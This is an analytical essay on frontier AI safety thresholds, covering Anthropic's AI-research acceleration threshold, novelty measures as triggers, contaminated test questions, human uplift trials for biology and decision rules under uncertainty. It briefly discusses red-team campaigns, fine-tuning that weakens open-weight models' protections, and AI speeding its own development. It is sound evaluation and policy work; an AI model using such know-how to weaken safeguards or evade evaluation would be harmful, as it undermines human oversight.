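Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably had not crossed the threshold, but they criticised how Anthropic reached its conclusion. Most of the case depended on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also wanted independent specialists to check the biological and chemical evidence, as outside testers had done for other risks.

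The reviewers suspected poor elicitation in one automated test of analysing and designing RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which the reviewers priced at about $50. At their estimate of $150 to $250 an hour, a person's time would cost between $300 and $750. Money is a crude way to compare human and machine effort, so this doesn't prove that the model would have done better with a larger budget. Anthropic could test that by raising the budget in steps and reporting whether the score kept improving.

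In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### A threshold for the pace of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is based on how fast AI is improving. It is meant to identify when AI begins to speed up its own development so much that other dangerous capabilities could arrive very quickly. A model with no original ideas could help cross the threshold by running thousands of routine experiments, but one brilliant discovery would not be enough unless overall progress sped up.

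The definition has changed several times. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in version 3.1 Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The two differ because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

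Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the usual rate of progress. For this second way, it must also be plausible that the automation of research is responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

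Doubling the rate means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. The doubled rate is therefore 81-fold a year, not 18-fold, because two ordinary years multiply to 9 × 9.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Under version 3.4, the new rate of progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose AI capabilities had been rising by 10 points a year and would have slowed to 4 without help from AI. If AI research tools keep the rate at 10, progress is two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but no faster than before, so it would not meet the threshold. Anthropic argues that AI would then only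 be offsetting a slowdown, so the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement also includes a measure of pace. A model reaches the threshold if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if progress runs at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic requires only a doubling of the pace of progress and can act before it happens.

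In its system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress caused by AI, and said that neither model was close to replacing its researchers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's risk reporting in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold by then.

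Within a week, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the sequence through the company's documents. In an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". A second amendment to the prospectus, filed the next day, said that Anthropic had met it "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

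As Zinner points out, the last two statements can both be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of Anthropic's research. The word "expect" in the policy allows the company to declare the threshold met before any existing model has caused the doubling. OpenAI's first response to Astra had a similar advantage, because OpenAI acted on what it could not rule out instead of waiting for proof.

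The evidence that progress is accelerating includes more than predictions. In a companion report published with its review, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This estimate is narrower than the policy's measure, which covers AI capabilities as a whole. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the data support Anthropic's conclusion or METR's estimate.

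## What each measure of novelty would do as a trigger

OpenAI and Anthropic define most of their thresholds by what a model lets people do. A company could instead promise extra safeguards once a model "goes beyond its training data". This is less objective than it sounds, because the company would have to choose a measure of novelty. Most of the available measures would trigger the safeguards for nearly every model, for almost none, or unpredictably.

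*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) lists three requirements for a capability threshold. Evaluators must be able to measure the capability fairly easily, reaching the threshold must make a particular threat more likely, and experts must be able to agree on whether a result reaches it. It also advises settling the definition before testing begins. The table shows how each measure would work as a trigger.

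| Measure | When the promise would take effect | Who could run it | How the developer could influence the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Almost always with many coordinates, seldom with a few | Anyone with the training data | Choose the embedding and the number of coordinates |
| Density or distance | Erratically | Anyone with the training data or a good sample of it | Choose the coordinates, distance measure and cut-off |
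| Text overlap | Almost always for long word sequences | Anyone with the training data | Choose the sequence length, or make the model's word choices less random |
| Contamination audit | Erratically, and too often if the audit is weak | The developer by searching, outsiders less reliably | Choose the reference set, or withhold token probabilities |
| Fresh test | When the model solves enough new problems, with a lot of noise if the test is small | Anyone with new problems, access to the model and a budget | Choose the difficulty, the budget and the number of attempts |
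| Prior-art search | Rarely, and often late | Specialists in the field | Decide how long to search and what counts as a match |
| Creativity scale | Erratically, depending on the grader | Anyone, though specialists do it better | Choose the grader and the description of earlier methods |
| Base-model comparison | Often with few attempts, seldom with many | Usually only the developer | Choose the number of attempts and which version is the base |

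A company can't use a trigger that nearly always takes effect to decide which models need safeguards. If the trigger were based on text overlap, the promise would have covered Transformer-XL, the early model trained on Wikipedia. Text from the largest Pythia model was less novel than text from the smallest, so a cut-off between the two could lead a company to restrict the weaker model and release the stronger one.

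A contamination audit would trigger safeguards indirectly. If a model passes a test and the audit finds no contamination, the company concludes that the model went beyond its training data. An audit that misses most contamination would therefore trigger the safeguards too often. A badly matched reference set would trigger them too rarely, because it would make clean tests look contaminated and give the company a reason to dismiss a high score.

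Using a prior-art search as a trigger would reverse the usual incentive to claim novelty, because a company hoping to avoid a costly safeguard would want to find a precedent. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may intentionally or unintentionally underestimate risks to stay below a threshold, and recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify.

Of the eight measures, a fresh test comes closest to what the promise seems to mean, and outsiders can run it. But it has the same basic problem as the others, which is that going beyond the training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a capability to be dangerous.

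### A test with leaked questions

Suppose a dangerous-capability test has 100 questions and the company's threshold is a score of 50%. The model saw 30 of the questions in training. Averaged over repeated attempts, it gets 95% of those right and 45% of the other 70. Its overall score is

(30 × 95% + 70 × 45%) / 100 = (28.5 + 31.5) / 100 = 60%.

The model is over the threshold. If the company drops the 30 leaked questions, the score falls to 45% and the model is under it.

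Dropping recalled answers makes sense if the threshold concerns new hazards, such as weapons or software flaws that nobody has described. The company then needs to know how the model handles problems it hasn't seen, and recalled answers are poor evidence of that.

If the threshold concerns known hazards, dropping leaked questions is often a mistake, because recalled answers can help people cause harm too. How the questions leaked also matters. A model trained on the answer key may know that the answer to question 12 is C without being able to explain anything to a user, whereas one trained on the textbook behind the question has the knowledge the question was meant to test. Asking for the same information in an open-ended form would help separate the two cases.

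Even when it is right to remove the leaked questions, the corrected score doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. For 45% on 70 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 57%. If every true success rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is still about a 20% chance that the true rate is above 50%. The leaked questions may also have been easier than the rest. If the model would have solved 62% of them without seeing them beforehand, its score on the whole test would have been 50%.

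The company in this example knows which questions leaked, but an outsider usually wouldn't. If leaked questions score half a standard deviation higher on a measure of familiarity to the model, the approximation from Shihab and colleagues implies that an audit of this test would detect a 30% leak only about 44% of the time. Even then, the audit would show only that some questions leaked, not which ones.

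The developer would usually decide which questions to remove, and it would gain from removing those the model got right. It could reduce this conflict of interest by fixing the matching rule in advance and having someone who hasn't seen the scores apply it. Publishing the scores from before and after the removal would let outsiders see how much difference it makes.

### Abilities that others can bring out

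If a trained model is compared with its base model over many attempts, an ability that light training can bring out would usually not count as new. But if the developer can bring it out with little training, so can other people with access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. A finding that training only elicited an ability therefore suggests that the base model may already have needed safeguards.

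OpenAI's framework takes this into account. It treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and calls for tests on a version that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the tests may include fine-tuning. OpenAI may also have to reassess a model if it releases the weights or starts allowing fine-tuning.

Open weights make the problem worse because a developer can't take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that comparing a model with existing tools at release doesn't settle how much harm it could eventually cause. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who could get past its protections. Further fine-tuning could weaken those protections.

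With enough data and computing power, though, someone could train almost any model to do almost anything, so a threshold that counts latent abilities has to limit the effort involved. A sensible limit is the effort that the people in the threat model could manage, which is roughly how OpenAI describes the aim of its tests.

### Testing what people can do

A functional test checks whether people can do something with a model that they couldn't do without it. It needs no access to the training data.

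Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in a real laboratory and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five standard tasks without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

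Because there were few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have considerably reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

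A company using these numbers would need to decide who bears the burden of proof. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes requiring either the average estimate or the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold. If the threshold were a doubling of the success rate, the pooled result would pass under the first option and fail under the second. Using the upper end gives the developer a reason to run larger trials, while using the average lets it benefit from a small, inconclusive one.

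Computer-based tests can give a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, so a trial with inexperienced users may understate what a practised user could achieve.

Good advice isn't enough to show that a model makes a difference, either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defined in advance who counted as a non-expert, which tools the comparison group could use and what counted as a material improvement. One group wrote hypothetical plans using public tools, another used a model from the start, and a third began without a model, then revised its plans with one. Experts graded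 the plans without knowing which group had written them. On one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four areas studied, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools in only one.

### Cost, small panels and the baseline year

Human trials are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to a researcher who helped run it and described it for METR (2026). Four new leading models came out during the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and system, so a result from mid-2025 is a weak guide to the models of late 2026.

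The METR researcher replies that trials cost about as much as major biology benchmarks, and that adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. He proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. This seems reasonable for a model that a company can restrict later. He acknowledges that it doesn't work for releases that nobody can reverse, or when the danger in the months between trials would be too great.

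Thresholds about novel weapons are also hard to apply because they concern what experts can do, and there are few experts to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that practical limits can lead companies to use small samples or their own employees, who may have better technical skills than the people they are meant to represent. It recommends disclosing how evaluators designed the task, as far as security allows, and not overstating the results of small studies.

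A small panel can still be informative if its results would be very different for a dangerous model and an acceptable one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines an expert campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If a dangerous model gave a harmful answer to one fixed prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to provide as much evidence.

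Those rates are invented, and real panels rarely report theirs. Measuring the 90% requires a positive control, meaning a model known to have the ability, and there may be none if no model has reached the threshold. But if the threshold compares a model with a world-leading specialist, evaluators could give one team a real specialist instead of a model. If the graders couldn't detect the specialist's effect, their failure to detect an effect from the model would mean little.

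The choice of baseline year can also determine whether a capability counts as new. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model among the possible baselines. Many policies don't make clear which baseline they use. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, examined the cybersecurity thresholds of three leading companies and found that only Google DeepMind's specified a baseline, which was a world "without generative AI".

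Both *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warn that a baseline that moves forward with each release can hide growth in the total danger. But a fixed baseline gets harder to reproduce. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for their comparison group, but four of its 76 members still reported using them occasionally. A fixed baseline can also lead a company to withhold a model that adds nothing to what its competitors already offer.

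Companies can avoid much of this difficulty by making both comparisons. An early baseline shows whether AI has made something dangerous possible, and a current one shows how much a particular release adds. Anthropic already separates the two to some extent in its policy, where it promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is limited.

A measured improvement in people's abilities is only one part of an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts at some fraud each year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 2%, the harm doubles to $20 million. If it also doubles the number of attempts, the harm doubles again to $40 million.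 A trial that measures only success rates would miss the second doubling.

Anterola and colleagues estimate such figures for cybercrime, using many assumptions, but find the evidence in biology too thin to support a numerical threshold. Forecasts are one substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement. That the likelihood rose less than the improvement suggests that they expected other obstacles to remain.

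### Deciding when the evidence is unclear

A company will often have to decide before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. Let p be the probability that it has. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards costs 20 units and that adding safeguards to a harmless one costs 1 unit. Going without safeguards then has an expected cost of 20p, and adding them has an expected cost of 1 − p. Safeguards are the better choice when

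20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21,

which is about 4.8%. Kaur derives the same rule in terms of odds. In her example, a missed danger costs 100 times as much as a needless delay, so the break-even probability is about 1%.

Under this rule, the model in the leaked-question example should get safeguards even though its score of 45% was below the 50% threshold. The chance that its true rate was above the threshold was about 20%, more than four times the break-even probability of 4.8%. If the score stayed at 45%, the company would need roughly 275 clean questions to bring that chance below the break-even probability.

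The calculation assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevented only half of it, the ratio would be 10 to 1 and the break-even probability about 9%. The calculation also requires a threshold clear enough to estimate the probability of crossing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy at only 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers.

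The 4.8% is a probability that a threshold has been crossed, not an acceptable probability of disaster. Other industries limit the probability of disaster directly. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, and nobody has the accident records needed to calculate comparable figures for AI.

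One objection is that the rule could leave the safeguards on permanently. Suppose a company starts with even odds that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would give harmful answers to 1% of prompts while an acceptable model would do so for 0.5%. If the model gives no harmful answers in testing, the company needs 595 independent prompts, by Kaur's formula, to bring the odds down to 1 in 20. If both rates were ten times lower, it would need 5,987. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, it could never clear a model if the harmful rate to be ruled out was below about 6 in 100,000. Every later model would then trip the threshold, and people might stop taking the threshold seriously.

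But the company wouldn't start from even odds for every model. If a model fails at the basic steps of a dangerous task, the initial probability may already be far below 4.8%. Companies can also use evidence that can shift the odds much faster than fixed prompts, such as the expert campaigns in Kaur's example. A company that promises to apply safeguards under doubt should state in advance what evidence would let it remove them, so that outsiders can tell whether the removal is justified.

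For some capabilities, permanent safeguards are the right result. Once models can help novices with a known hazard, later models will probably be able to as well. The safeguards should then become routine, as they have at Anthropic for non-novel weapons, and the company can focus on the next threshold.

The response can also depend on the probability. If pausing development cost ten times as much as adding safeguards and prevented the same harm, a pause would make sense only above a probability of about 33%. At 20%, the model in the example would get safeguards but no pause. The METR researcher recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are urgent, partly because early use helps developers block fewer legitimate questions. Blocking fewer of them would make a false alarm less harmful and justify acting at an even lower probability.

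The rule depends most on the ratio of the harm from a missed danger to the harm from a false alarm, which no experiment can determine. A company bears much of the harm from a false alarm, through lost sales and delays, but other people would bear most of the harm from a missed danger. If the company counted only a tenth of that harm, its ratio would be 2 to 1 and it would wait for a probability of 33%, so in the leaked-question example it would release the model without safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions proposals to involve the public in setting thresholds, such as through panels representing different groups. The public's judgement would probably matter most in setting this ratio.
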